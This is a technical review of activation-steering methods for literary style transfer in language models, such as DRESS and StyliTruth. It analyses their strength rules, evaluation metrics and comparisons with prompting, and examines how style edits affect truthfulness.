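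Ma and colleagues don't mention a sign convention in their paper, so anyone reusing the method should check that the code has one. DRESS scored better than its fixed-strength version in their tests, which suggests that the adaptation worked at least partly as intended but doesn't prove that the signs were right.

Even with the right signs, the rule uses the direction of the gap but not its length, so an activation that is almost at the target gets the same push as one a hundred times further away in the same direction. DRESS also keeps pushing activations that have reached the target. When an activation matches the styled average along one direction, $\gamma_i$ is 0 but the push is still $\lambda\beta_i$. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 3, so this push is three times the average difference between styled and plain text. In the example, the activation has already passed the target along the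 second direction, and the edit moves it a further 0.25 the same way.

The adaptation is also fairly mild for most directions. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squares of the $\gamma_i$ add up to at most 1, so the root mean square of the $\gamma_i$ over 16 directions is at most 0.25. It is smaller still if much of the gap lies outside the style subspace, which seems likely because the styled average comes only from the last tokens of finished answers.

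### Stopping at the target

StyliTruth, the method in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, builds on DRESS but sets the strength differently. Its edit for style is

$$\sum_i k\,\frac{\sigma_i}{d}\,(g \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

where $g$ is the same gap as before, $\sigma_i$ is the singular value of direction $i$, $d$ is the number of entries in the head's activation and $k$ is the overall strength. The edit moves each coordinate in proportion to its distance from the target. It shrinks to zero as the activation approaches the target, and pulls the activation back if it has gone too far. The sign of $v_i$ makes no difference, because $v_i$ appears twice.

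In the example, suppose $k\sigma_i/d$ is 0.5 for both directions. The edit is then (0.5, −0.5, 0), which halves the gap along each direction. DRESS would move the activation the opposite way along the second direction.

The factor $k\sigma_i/d$ determines how close this rule brings the activation to the target. A factor of 1 closes the gap in one step, and a factor above 2 leaves the activation further from the target than it started. The factor grows with the number of contrast pairs, because $\sigma_i^2$ is a sum over all of them. If the differences along a direction have a typical size of 1 and $d$ is 128, then 4,000 pairs give a factor of about $0.49k$, while 40 pairs give only $0.05k$. Anyone who changes the size of the dataset therefore has to tune $k$ again. Dividing $\sigma_i$ by the square root of the number of pairs would avoid this.

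Pulling activations towards a target also makes them more alike. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 3 along some direction and the target is 5. A factor of 0.5 moves them to 3 and 4, which halves the difference between them. If that difference carries meaning as well as style, some of the meaning is lost. Adding the same vector to both tokens would preserve the difference, and DRESS comes closer to this because its pushes vary only modestly. It isn't clear from the formulas which rule preserves more meaning, and the StyliTruth experiments don't compare the two rules with everything else held equal.

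### Editing only some of the tokens

Another option is to leave a token alone if its activation already looks right. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this for honesty and compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They used a system prompt to tell a model to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. Neither trait is purely a style, though compassion is partly a matter of tone.

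They train a classifier to separate good answers from bad ones by their activations. It supplies a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a threshold $m$. For each token, the method computes the projection $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$, which is how far the activation $h$ already lies along that direction. It edits the token only if $\rho < m$, in one of two ways:

$$\text{target:}\quad h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v, \qquad s = \mu^{+} + a\,\sigma^{+}$$

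$$\text{mirror:}\quad h' = h + 2a\,(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\sigma^{+}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for good answers, and $a$ is the steering strength. The first version moves every edited token to the same point $s$. With $a = 1$, the second reflects the token across the threshold, so tokens far below it move a long way and tokens just below it hardly move. If the threshold is 0, $s$ is 5, the mirror strength is 1 and the fixed method adds 4 to everything, three tokens would change as follows:

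| Projection before | Fixed strength | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

In practice, the best settings were much stronger than this. For honesty on Llama-3.3-70B, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. This standard deviation is for whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens do. The mirror method worked best with $a = 4$, which would move the token at −3 to 21. So neither method simply returns activations to their normal range.

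A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence:

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad system prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, fixed strength | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

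The selective methods restored the traits no better than a fixed strength did, but they had fewer side effects. At these settings, fixed steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, and at higher strengths the scores collapsed. The mirror method preserved those scores best. The target method did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, activations for ordinary questions fell below or close to the threshold, so the method edited many tokens that had nothing to do with lying.

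In conversations of 5 or 10 turns, the model repeated itself most with fixed steering and least with the mirror method. Fixed steering towards compassion also made the answers less coherent as the conversation went on. At high strengths, it lengthened single answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

The mirror method's advantage may come partly from having less effect, since it scored 13 points lower on honesty than fixed steering did. The target method's results are more convincing, because it preserved general ability while scoring only 3 points lower on compassion.

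These savings may be smaller for style. An honesty edit can leave most ordinary text alone, but a Shakespeare edit is supposed to change ordinary text, so most tokens would probably start below the threshold. A threshold, which DRESS lacks, would help more later in the answer, when the text is already archaic and needs no further push.

### Searching for the strongest usable edit

A3S, the method that imitates an author from a sample text, uses one strength for the whole output but searches for it separately for each input. Tran and colleagues generate the output at several strengths and reject any version that repeats itself, runs to the length limit without coming to an end, or has word probabilities too far from those of the unedited model. The search has three stages:

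1. On one sample input, find the highest usable strength between 0 and 1 by repeatedly halving the range.
2. For each new input, start from the average of the strengths found so far. Go up in steps of 0.05 until the output fails, or down until it passes.
3. Refine the strength around that point by maximizing

$$J(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha \times \text{output length}}{1 + \text{penalty}}$$

The penalty grows as the steered word probabilities move away from the unedited ones or concentrate on a few words. The score favours strong edits and long outputs that haven't broken down, but it doesn't measure the author's style or the meaning of the source text. Each search starts from earlier results, so the same request could get a slightly different strength depending on earlier requests.

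On development texts from Reddit, with Llama-3.2-3B, the search compared with fixed strengths as follows:

| Strength | Style similarity | Meaning similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.910 |
| 0.4 | 0.307 | 0.874 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.689 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.296 |
| Search for each input | 0.480 | 0.694 |

As the edit gets stronger, style similarity rises and then falls, much as single words do in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Searching for the best strength for each input gives a better style score than any fixed strength, but it loses more meaning than a fixed strength of 0.5. The fairest comparison is with a fixed strength of 0.6, which preserves about as much meaning but scores 0.095 lower on style, so the search has a real benefit. Someone who cares more about meaning could still reasonably prefer a fixed strength of 0.4.

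The benefit of the search seems to depend on the model and the vector. With A3S on Qwen3-4B, the search raised the style score from 0.704 to 0.756 and the meaning score from 0.819 to 0.848, compared with a fixed strength of 0.5. These style scores use a different scale from those in the table. With Konen and colleagues' vector on the same model, the style score hardly changed, but the meaning score rose from 0.485 to 0.720, probably because a strength of 0.5 was too high for that vector.

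The search added 11.7 seconds in the Llama test, compared with 15.6 for a plain binary search. On Qwen, A3S needed an average of 23.4 model calls with the search and 17 without it. In both cases, 16 of the calls build the author's vector, which the editor can reuse, so each further text takes about 7.4 calls with the search and one without it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a more cautious procedure that first finds the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then chooses the lower strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. A3S carries out the first step and stays close to the strength at which the output degenerates. For style editing, the limit on quality loss could be a minimum similarity in meaning, since a program can measure that similarity for each candidate output.

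### Steering only the first tokens

An editor can also limit an edit by ending it early. Some of Herbster and colleagues' results suggest that the beginning matters most. Fixed steering raised honesty to 75 when it included the prompt, but only to 38 when it was applied just to the tokens the model generated. Much of the increase evidently came from editing the prompt's activations, perhaps because this weakened the instruction to be dishonest.

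Zhu and Zhu (2026) go further in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers the model only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens, then lets it continue without steering. In one example, they steered a model towards refusal at a single token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions. The model's next word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse.

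The effect of such a brief edit can last because later tokens attend to the edited activation, as they do to the words of a prompt, and because the words already written become part of the model's input. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's activation can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. The proof covers one attention head with the other activations held fixed. Their experiments don't show whether attention to the edited activation matters more than the words already written.

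They also work out how much stronger a one-token edit has to be to replace a longer one. If the longer edit has strength $\lambda$ at a set of positions $S$, the matching strength at a single position $j$ is

$$\lambda_j = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the weight that the attention head gives to position $i$. If the head attends equally to ten positions, steering one of them takes ten times the strength. The match is exact when steering doesn't change the attention weights. In a test that replaced steering at 128 positions with steering at one, this strength gave the smallest average error among those tried. But the formula concerns the output of one head, and a perfect match could reproduce the side effects of the longer edit too.

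Zhu and Zhu tested edits lasting one and five tokens on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a maths problem. The short edits often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, while the models answered more test questions correctly. They even worked for the format of the final answer, which comes only after long reasoning. Editing five tokens generally gave more control than editing one, but reduced accuracy somewhat. In several cases, steering throughout or methods that gradually reduce or adapt the strength still had the strongest effect.

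The comparison may be somewhat unfair to steering throughout, because the researchers tried ordinary additive steering only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. A long edit might work best at a strength between these, such as 0.3. Prompting was a strong competitor on sentiment and politeness, the two tasks closest to style. Steering did better on refusals and on getting models to write a mathematical answer as plain text, which they didn't usually do.

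The first few words of a reply largely settle whether it is a refusal, but an archaic style has to continue in every sentence. The style may well keep itself going, since a model that has just written "thou" is more likely to write "hast". But Zhu and Zhu didn't test literary styles, and they leave longer texts to future work. They also measured side effects by accuracy on test questions and didn't check whether steered answers kept their meaning. Even a push that ends after one token could change the opening words of a reply like the one about tourist attractions, and so change the rest of it.

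## How much meaning is lost for how much style

Choosing a steering strength means deciding how much meaning to give up for how much style, which requires measuring both. According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), researchers working on text style transfer at first measured only whether a rewritten sentence had the target style. They added a content score after noticing that the rewritten sentence could have a different meaning, and then a fluency score because a sentence could pass both tests and still read badly.

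### The scores and their product

Ma and colleagues use one score of each kind. For a test of $N$ questions, where $a_j$ is the unedited answer to question $j$ and $a'_j$ is the edited one, the scores are

$$\text{style intensity} = \frac{\text{number of edited answers classified as the target style}}{N}$$

$$\text{semantic preservation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos\big(e(a_j),\, e(a'_j)\big)$$

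$$\text{fluency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + \log \text{PPL}(a'_j)}$$

The classifier in the first formula is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model. In the second, $e(a)$ is the text embedding of an answer. In the third, PPL is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict:

$$\log \text{PPL}(a) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(t_k)$$

Here $p(t_k)$ is the probability that the unedited model assigns to the answer's $k$-th token given the earlier ones. A perplexity of 5 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among five equally likely tokens. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 5 gives a fluency of 0.38, and a perplexity of 50 gives 0.20. Only perfectly predictable text gets 1.

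The overall score is the product of the three. For DRESS on the Shakespearean style, it is

$$0.995 \times 0.733 \times 0.396 \approx 0.289$$

or 28.9%. This doesn't mean that 71% of the answers failed. The fluency factor alone takes away 60%, and it is close to 0.4 for every method, so the overall score is useful only for comparing methods.

### DRESS against six other methods

The main experiment used Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and 400 test questions per style. Half were lines of dialogue from the source works, and half were ordinary chatbot questions. Two of the six competing methods were fine-tuning and prompting with three examples. The other four edit activations. Mean-Centring adds a difference of means to six whole layers, and RepE adds the first principal component of the difference vectors to eleven layers. Truth Forest combines several roughly perpendicular directions in 48 attention heads,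 and ITI uses one direction in each of 64 heads. DRESS\* is DRESS with a fixed strength. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Red Chamber: style | Meaning | Fluency | Overall | Shakespeare: style | Meaning | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 93.0 | 66.2 | 36.8 | 22.7 | 98.0 | 69.9 | 37.8 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.3 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 95.5 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 24.5 |
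| Mean-Centring | 77.5 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 15.5 | 94.5 | 71.5 | 35.3 | 23.9 |
| RepE | 58.5 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 16.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 34.3 | 21.1 |
| Truth Forest | 99.0 | 69.7 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 38.2 | 26.8 |
| ITI | 84.7 | 70.3 | 36.7 | 21.8 | 99.5 | 70.5 | 36.3 | 25.5 |
| DRESS\* | 89.0 | 70.9 | 37.8 | 23.8 | 99.0 | 71.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 |
| DRESS | 97.0 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 29.1 | 99.5 | 73.3 | 39.6 | 28.9 |

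DRESS has the best overall score in both styles, but about 95% of its lead in each comes from adapting the strength. With a fixed strength, it beats the best competitor by 0.3 points on *Dream of the Red Chamber* and 0.1 on Shakespeare. Adapting the strength adds another 5.3 and 2.0 points, respectively.

The adaptation itself seems to help, despite the problem with its signs. The adaptive version could also have raised style intensity by editing more strongly on average, but stronger edits usually make the text less fluent, and here fluency rose too, from 37.8% to 42.4% for the novel.

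The subspace seems to add much less. ITI is the closest comparison, because it edits the same number of heads. DRESS\* preserves meaning better than ITI by 0.6 points in one style and 0.7 in the other. The subspace may still matter indirectly, if adapting the strength works well only within a few good directions. Testing this would require adapting the strength along all 128 directions of each head, which Ma and colleagues don't report doing.

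The overall score is the product of style intensity, fluency and semantic preservation, and DRESS's adaptive strength improves it mostly through the first two. On *Dream of the Red Chamber*, it multiplied style intensity by 1.09 and fluency by 1.12, with no measured change in semantic preservation (a factor of 1.00). On Shakespeare, where almost every answer already had the style, the factors were 1.01 for style intensity, 1.04 for fluency and 1.03 for semantic preservation, so slightly less meaning was lost.

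The tables have no error bars, but some can be estimated. With 400 answers, a style intensity of 89.0% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the rise to 97.0% is too large to be luck. The rise from 99.0% to 99.5% is a difference of two answers. The uncertainty in semantic preservation depends on how much similarity varies between answers, which the researchers don't report. If the standard deviation were 10 points, each average would have a standard error of 0.5 points. The small lead of DRESS\* over ITI could then easily be chance, but the 2.8-point lead of DRESS over ITI on Shakespeare probably wouldn't be.

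Ma and colleagues also chose the strength and other settings by grid search, but they don't describe a separate set of questions for the search. If they searched on the test questions, the scores are somewhat too high for every method, especially those with more settings to adjust.

### Another model, fewer pairs and other strengths

DRESS also had the highest overall score on LLaMA-3-8B. For Shakespeare, it scored 32.7%, compared with 31.4% for ITI and 28.0% for prompting. For *Dream of the Red Chamber*, it scored 25.1%, compared with 21.2% for ITI and 10.6% for prompting. The researchers didn't test the fixed-strength version on this model, so the finding that adaptation provides most of the gain comes from only one model.

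With about 40 training pairs instead of 4,000, DRESS scored 24.7% on *Dream of the Red Chamber*. That is 4.4 points lower than with all the pairs, but still higher than prompting and slightly higher than DRESS\* with the full data. This suggests that adapting the strength improves the score more than using a hundred times as much data does.

As the overall strength $\lambda$ increases, the style gets stronger but meaning and fluency decline, so the overall score rises to a peak and then falls. Ma and colleagues show this for DRESS and ITI on *Dream of the Red Chamber*. DRESS scored higher overall at every strength they tried, and its answers degraded less than ITI's at high strengths.

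However, the same strength setting doesn't produce equally strong edits in the two methods. In DRESS, $\lambda$ multiplies the average difference between styled and plain activations, whereas ITI, as first published, scales its edit by how much activations normally vary. A fairer comparison would measure how much meaning each method preserves at the same style intensity. The main table roughly allows this for Shakespeare, where both methods reach 99.5% style intensity and DRESS scores 2.8 points higher for meaning and 3.3 points higher for fluency.

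### What the scores get wrong

The fluency score penalizes archaic language itself, because the unedited model assigns higher probabilities to modern text. If the model gives every token of a plain answer a probability of 50%, the fluency is 0.59. If a styled version replaces a fifth of those tokens with archaic ones that each have a probability of 2%, fluency drops to 0.43, although the sentence may be perfect Elizabethan English. *The Daunting Task* describes how earlier researchers avoided this by measuring perplexity with a model trained on the target style.

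Low perplexity doesn't prove that writing is good either. Language models readily predict more repetition after they have seen some, so "sadly sadly sadly" could get a high fluency score. Text that overuses a stock opening like "Verily" may get a smaller boost. RepE had the second-highest fluency on *Dream of the Red Chamber* but the lowest style intensity, so many of its answers probably read well because they were ordinary modern Chinese.

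The score for meaning has a similar fault, since an embedding can change with a text's style as well as its meaning. Comparing embeddings to measure content preservation goes back at least to *Style Transfer in Text* (2017), and Pauli, Augenstein and Assent tested how well it works in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (2025). They made two rewrites of each source sentence. The first changed the style a lot but kept the content, and the second stayed close to the original wording but contained an error. For example, in a headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president, the second rewrite replaced the Brazilian president with the Brazilian first lady.

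Three people rated how well each of the 500 rewrites preserved the content. The cosine similarity of embeddings had almost no correlation with their ratings (0.01). Scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which was asked to judge content preservation while allowing for the requested style, had a correlation of 0.82. On the outputs of older style transfer systems, the two measures had performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.64. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the faithful rewrites in those outputs also happened to be the ones closest to the source.

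Their test is deliberately hard on similarity scores because it combines the errors with the smallest changes of style. They also used a different embedding model from Ma and colleagues. So the result doesn't make the DRESS scores worthless, especially for Shakespeare, where all the methods change the style of nearly every answer. But a difference of a few points could reflect how archaic the answers are. The score might also miss the error in the tourist example, because an answer that lists famous attractions is still about that topic.

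It is also unclear what a good score would be, because Ma and colleagues don't report the semantic preservation of a faithful human rewrite or of an answer to an unrelated question. If a skilled writer's Shakespearean version of the plain answer scored 75%, DRESS's 73% would be close to the best we could expect, but if it scored 95%, DRESS would be losing a lot of meaning. Their training pairs could have provided a rough standard, since each pair is supposed to express the same meaning in two styles.

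The scale also shifts between experiments. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* reports semantic preservation of 49% for DRESS on one dataset and 82% on another, using the same formula. On LLaMA-3-8B, prompting scored 71.4% for *Dream of the Red Chamber* although most of its answers lacked the style, so a score near 70% doesn't necessarily mean that a strong style caused the loss of meaning.

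Multiplying the average scores for style and meaning also hides whether the same answers do well on both. Suppose two methods each produce the style in half of their answers, and each preserve the meaning perfectly in half and not at all in the rest. The first method's styled answers all preserve the meaning, while the second's all lose it. Both methods average 0.5 for style and 0.5 for meaning, so their products are equal, but half of the first method's answers are usable and none of the second's are. Multiplying the two scores for each answer before averaging would distinguish the methods. *Style Transfer in Text* warned against relying on one combined score because some uses need a stronger style and others need more faithful content.

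Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate each answer from 0 to 10. DRESS again came first, with 7.96 for *Dream of the Red Chamber* and 8.85 for Shakespeare, while the best competitors got 7.64 and 8.73. They gave GPT-4 only the question and the edited answer, so it could judge whether the answer had the right style and responded properly to the question, but not whether the unedited model would have said something else. GPT-4 had also written many of the styled training answers, which may favour methods that learned from those answers over prompting. That can't explain why DRESS beat ITI, though, because both learned from the same answers.

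### What human readers noticed

Human ratings avoid some of these problems. Diallo and colleagues steered an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, editing every layer. This gave 48 texts for each of 19 prompts, such as "Describe a piece of art". They recruited 227 people and kept 190, excluding most of the others because they did poorly on a test of recognizing emotions in text or finished too quickly. For each prompt, ten people read all 48 texts and rated them from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility.

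The average ratings for disgust and fear show the trade-off most clearly:

| Strength | Disgust | Comprehensibility | Fear | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of about 0.15, because the quality of the text generally declines beyond it. This is cautious, since disgust and fear had gained only about a third of their eventual intensity at that strength. At 0.25, fear had gained 80% of its eventual intensity, with a drop in comprehensibility of 0.6 points. Going from 0.25 to 0.35 made little sense for disgust, which rose by 0.3 points while comprehensibility fell by 1.9. When the text was steered towards surprise, its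 quality dropped steeply and readers saw no more surprise than before.

The researchers calculated the average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic scores from ratings of emotional intensity, although the abstract describes it as close agreement on quality. The correlations for the six emotions range from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. The average is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each emotion contributes only eight pairs of averages, and any two scores that rise with the editing strength will correlate. For comprehensibility, the researchers give no correlation, but they show that the human and automatic curves begin to fall at about the same strength.

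Readers also noticed side effects that the emotion classifier mostly missed. When the researchers steered towards disgust, the average anger rating rose from 1.0 to 3.1 at a strength of 0.30. Individual readers disagreed a good deal, but averages over ten readers were fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise.

The readers never saw the unedited text alongside the steered one, so their ratings don't show whether the steering preserved the meaning. One example suggests that it often didn't. Asked about a typical family's day in the 1980s, the unedited model described a spaghetti dinner and an evening of television. When steered towards anger at a strength of 0.20, the model wrote a clear description of a different family, in which the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones and the mother washes everything by hand.

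### Steering compared with prompting

DRESS beat prompting in both styles and on both models. In the same month, January 2025, a much larger comparison found the reverse. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, steered two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards 500 concepts. They took the concepts from a published list of features in the models' activations and gave each method up to 144 training examples per concept. A language model then scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($C$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean

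$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing. Because Wu and colleagues combine the scores before averaging, a method can't make up for irrelevant answers with fluent ones elsewhere. On average, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, and the simple difference of means scored 0.239.

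Ma and colleagues also found that the simple difference of means does worse than prompting, which resolves part of the conflict. They claim an advantage only for more elaborate methods, and *AxBench* didn't test DRESS.

The prompts differed too. In *AxBench*, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. Ma and colleagues asked for answers in the style of Shakespeare's plays and added three example lines, such as "That were the Slaues of drinke, and thralles of sleepe?", without the questions they answer. Their Chinese prompt also told the model to imagine being a character in the novel, which encourages it to change the content of its answer as well as the style. This may be one reason prompting preserved meaning less well than DRESS in the Chinese test, where prompting scored 66.2%. A prompt that asked the model to keep the content of its normal answer would be a stronger baseline.

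The targets and the scoring also favoured different methods. A concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge is easy to name in a prompt, while the style of an 18th-century novel is harder to describe. In *AxBench*, a steered answer is supposed to contain the concept and must be relevant, but it need not say what the unedited model would have said. *AxBench* therefore rewards a change of content that Ma and colleagues would count as damage.

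### Newer comparisons

Steering methods have since caught up with prompting on *AxBench* itself. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by measuring what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same answer through the model with and without an instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the activations. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, which is unlike adding the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained an edit that computes its own strength for each token:

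$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ are learned values that determine where to steer. The best version edits every layer, and its $z$, $w$ and $b$ are trained to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes. It scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. It scored higher because it expressed the concepts more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant.

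These experiments also offer some independent support for varying the strength of the edit, as DRESS does. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama-3.2-3B towards traits such as flattery by editing a single layer, varying the strength token by token raised the trait score from 79.3 to 91.1 at the same coherence. The advantage mostly disappeared when they edited every layer, perhaps because later layers can redistribute a constant edit.

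Sparse autoencoders, which did badly in *AxBench*, have also improved. In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), selecting features more carefully brings them close to the benchmark's score for LoRA fine-tuning, which was well below the score for prompting.

A wider look at side effects puts prompting ahead again. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models, including the one from Heyman and Vandeputte. They combined eleven side effects, among them fluency, knowledge, mathematical ability, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having larger side effects. These are some of their results in English for the 2-billion-parameter model, as changes on the 0 to 2 scales, with a calculated ratio in the last column:

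| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

The ratio is a little unfair to strong edits, since side effects tend to grow faster than the strength, but the two prompting rows are still informative. A prompt written for the concept loses far less relevance than the best steering method, while a fixed template loses slightly more. Whether prompting or steering does better could therefore depend on the quality of the prompt, and the prompts Ma and colleagues used look more like the template.

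Yang and colleagues didn't test DRESS or any literary style, and someone who wants a Shakespearean chatbot may not care equally about all eleven side effects. Imitating individual authors is closer to that use, and steering did better there. Tran and colleagues gave their prompting baseline the same help as A3S. The same model analysed the author's sample aspect by aspect and condensed the analysis into a list of style descriptors before it rewrote the text. On Reddit comments with Qwen3-4B, A3S still scored higher for both style and meaning. This fits the idea that editing is most useful for styles that are hard to put into words.

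All of these comparisons use small open models, most of them from 2024. In *AxBench*, prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model and about 1.1 on the 9-billion-parameter one, so it may do better still on today's much larger models. Prompting and steering can also be combined. When Heyman and Vandeputte did this to make Gemma-2-9B follow formatting instructions, accuracy rose from 85.7% with the prompt alone to as much as 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. On other models, the combination made the text somewhat less coherent. Ma and colleagues didn't test the combination on literary styles.

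## Keeping style edits from damaging truth and facts

A style edit can also make an answer false. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model edited to sound like Shakespeare. When asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans, the model appeared to reply that "fowls of the feathered sort can add up numbers as well as man".

This example is weaker than it looks. The reply came from DRESS, and the illustration leaves out its ending, which says that the birds' skill is "not to be compared" with human precision. Even the opening may be a denial, since its first words, "N neth erst been documented", look like a garbled version of "never has it been documented". A question about which country has the most Nobel laureates is a clearer case. The models edited with ITI and DRESS both answered Sweden, while the model edited with the new method, StyliTruth, correctly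 answered the United States.

Semantic preservation scores can miss factual errors, because an answer that names the wrong country is still about the same topic. They also don't measure whether the unedited answer was true, so a faithful restyling of a false answer scores well. In the English tests, a method that turns prompts into steering vectors scored 73.6% for semantic preservation, about the same as DRESS scored for Shakespeare in the DRESS paper. Only 8.3% of that method's answers were both truthful and informative.

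### Where style and truth overlap

Shen and colleagues use the style pairs from DRESS and add a second set of pairs for truth from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each of the 2,312 truth pairs has a true and a false answer to the same question. For every attention head in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, they average the differences within each set to get a style direction and a truth direction. They select heads by probe accuracy, as DRESS does, but make separate lists for style and truth, which share some heads.

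The researchers found that style and truth directions from different heads were close to perpendicular. When both directions came from the same head, they overlapped more in the shared heads than in the rest. The researchers conclude that this overlap is a primary cause of the lost truthfulness.

The result for different heads is weak evidence about whether the edits interfere, because each head has its own coordinates. The edits combine only after the output matrices, so one would have to compare them there.

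The result for shared heads is more relevant, but the first statistics for it were wrong. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported t = 2.7052, p = 0.0011 and an effect size of −0.717. A t of 2.7 can't give a two-sided p below about 0.007, regardless of the number of heads. The published version has t = 2.71, p = 0.01 and an effect size of 0.64, which are consistent with each other. They would fit a smaller group of roughly 18 to 36 heads, so the finding is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of a difference.

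The shared heads may look more entangled than the rest for reasons other than overlap inside the model. In a head that barely responds to style or truth, the average differences are mostly noise, and two noisy vectors tend to be almost perpendicular, which alone would make the other heads look less entangled. The data could also be responsible. Shen and colleagues assume that the two answers in a truth pair differ only in truthfulness, but when a question invites a misconception, the true answer often denies what the false one asserts. The truth direction may therefore include a cautious writing style.

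### Orthogonal deflation

In heads on only one list, StyliTruth finds a subspace in the same way as DRESS. In the shared heads, it uses a procedure called orthogonal deflation:

1. Apply SVD to the style differences and keep the first $K$ directions, which form the columns of a matrix $V_s$.
2. Remove the part of each truth difference $\delta_t$ that lies in this style subspace, which leaves $\tilde\delta_t = (I - V_s V_s^\top)\,\delta_t$.
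3. Apply SVD to these remainders and keep the first $K$ directions as the truth subspace. They are perpendicular to every direction in $V_s$.
4. While the model writes, move the activation towards the average styled answer within the style subspace, and towards the average truthful answer within the truth subspace.

Suppose a shared head's activation has only two numbers and the style direction is (1, 0). Two truth pairs give the differences (−5, 3) and (−3, 3). Their average is (−4, 3), so truthful answers tend to be less archaic. Step 2 turns both differences into (0, 3), and the new truth direction is (0, 1). If the edit strengths are fixed for simplicity, an edit of 5 along the style direction and 3 along the new truth direction moves the activation by (5, 3). Without deflation, the truth edit would be (−4, 3) and the total would be (1, 3), reducing the style shift from 5 to 1.

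Deflation therefore protects the style from the truth edit, but the style edit is unchanged and still reduces truth. It subtracts 4 along the original truth direction, (−0.8, 0.6), and the new truth edit adds back only 1.8. Making up the loss would take a truth edit of about 6.7 instead of 3. Another option is to remove the truth directions from the style edit, which would weaken the style. Shen and colleagues don't report trying this.

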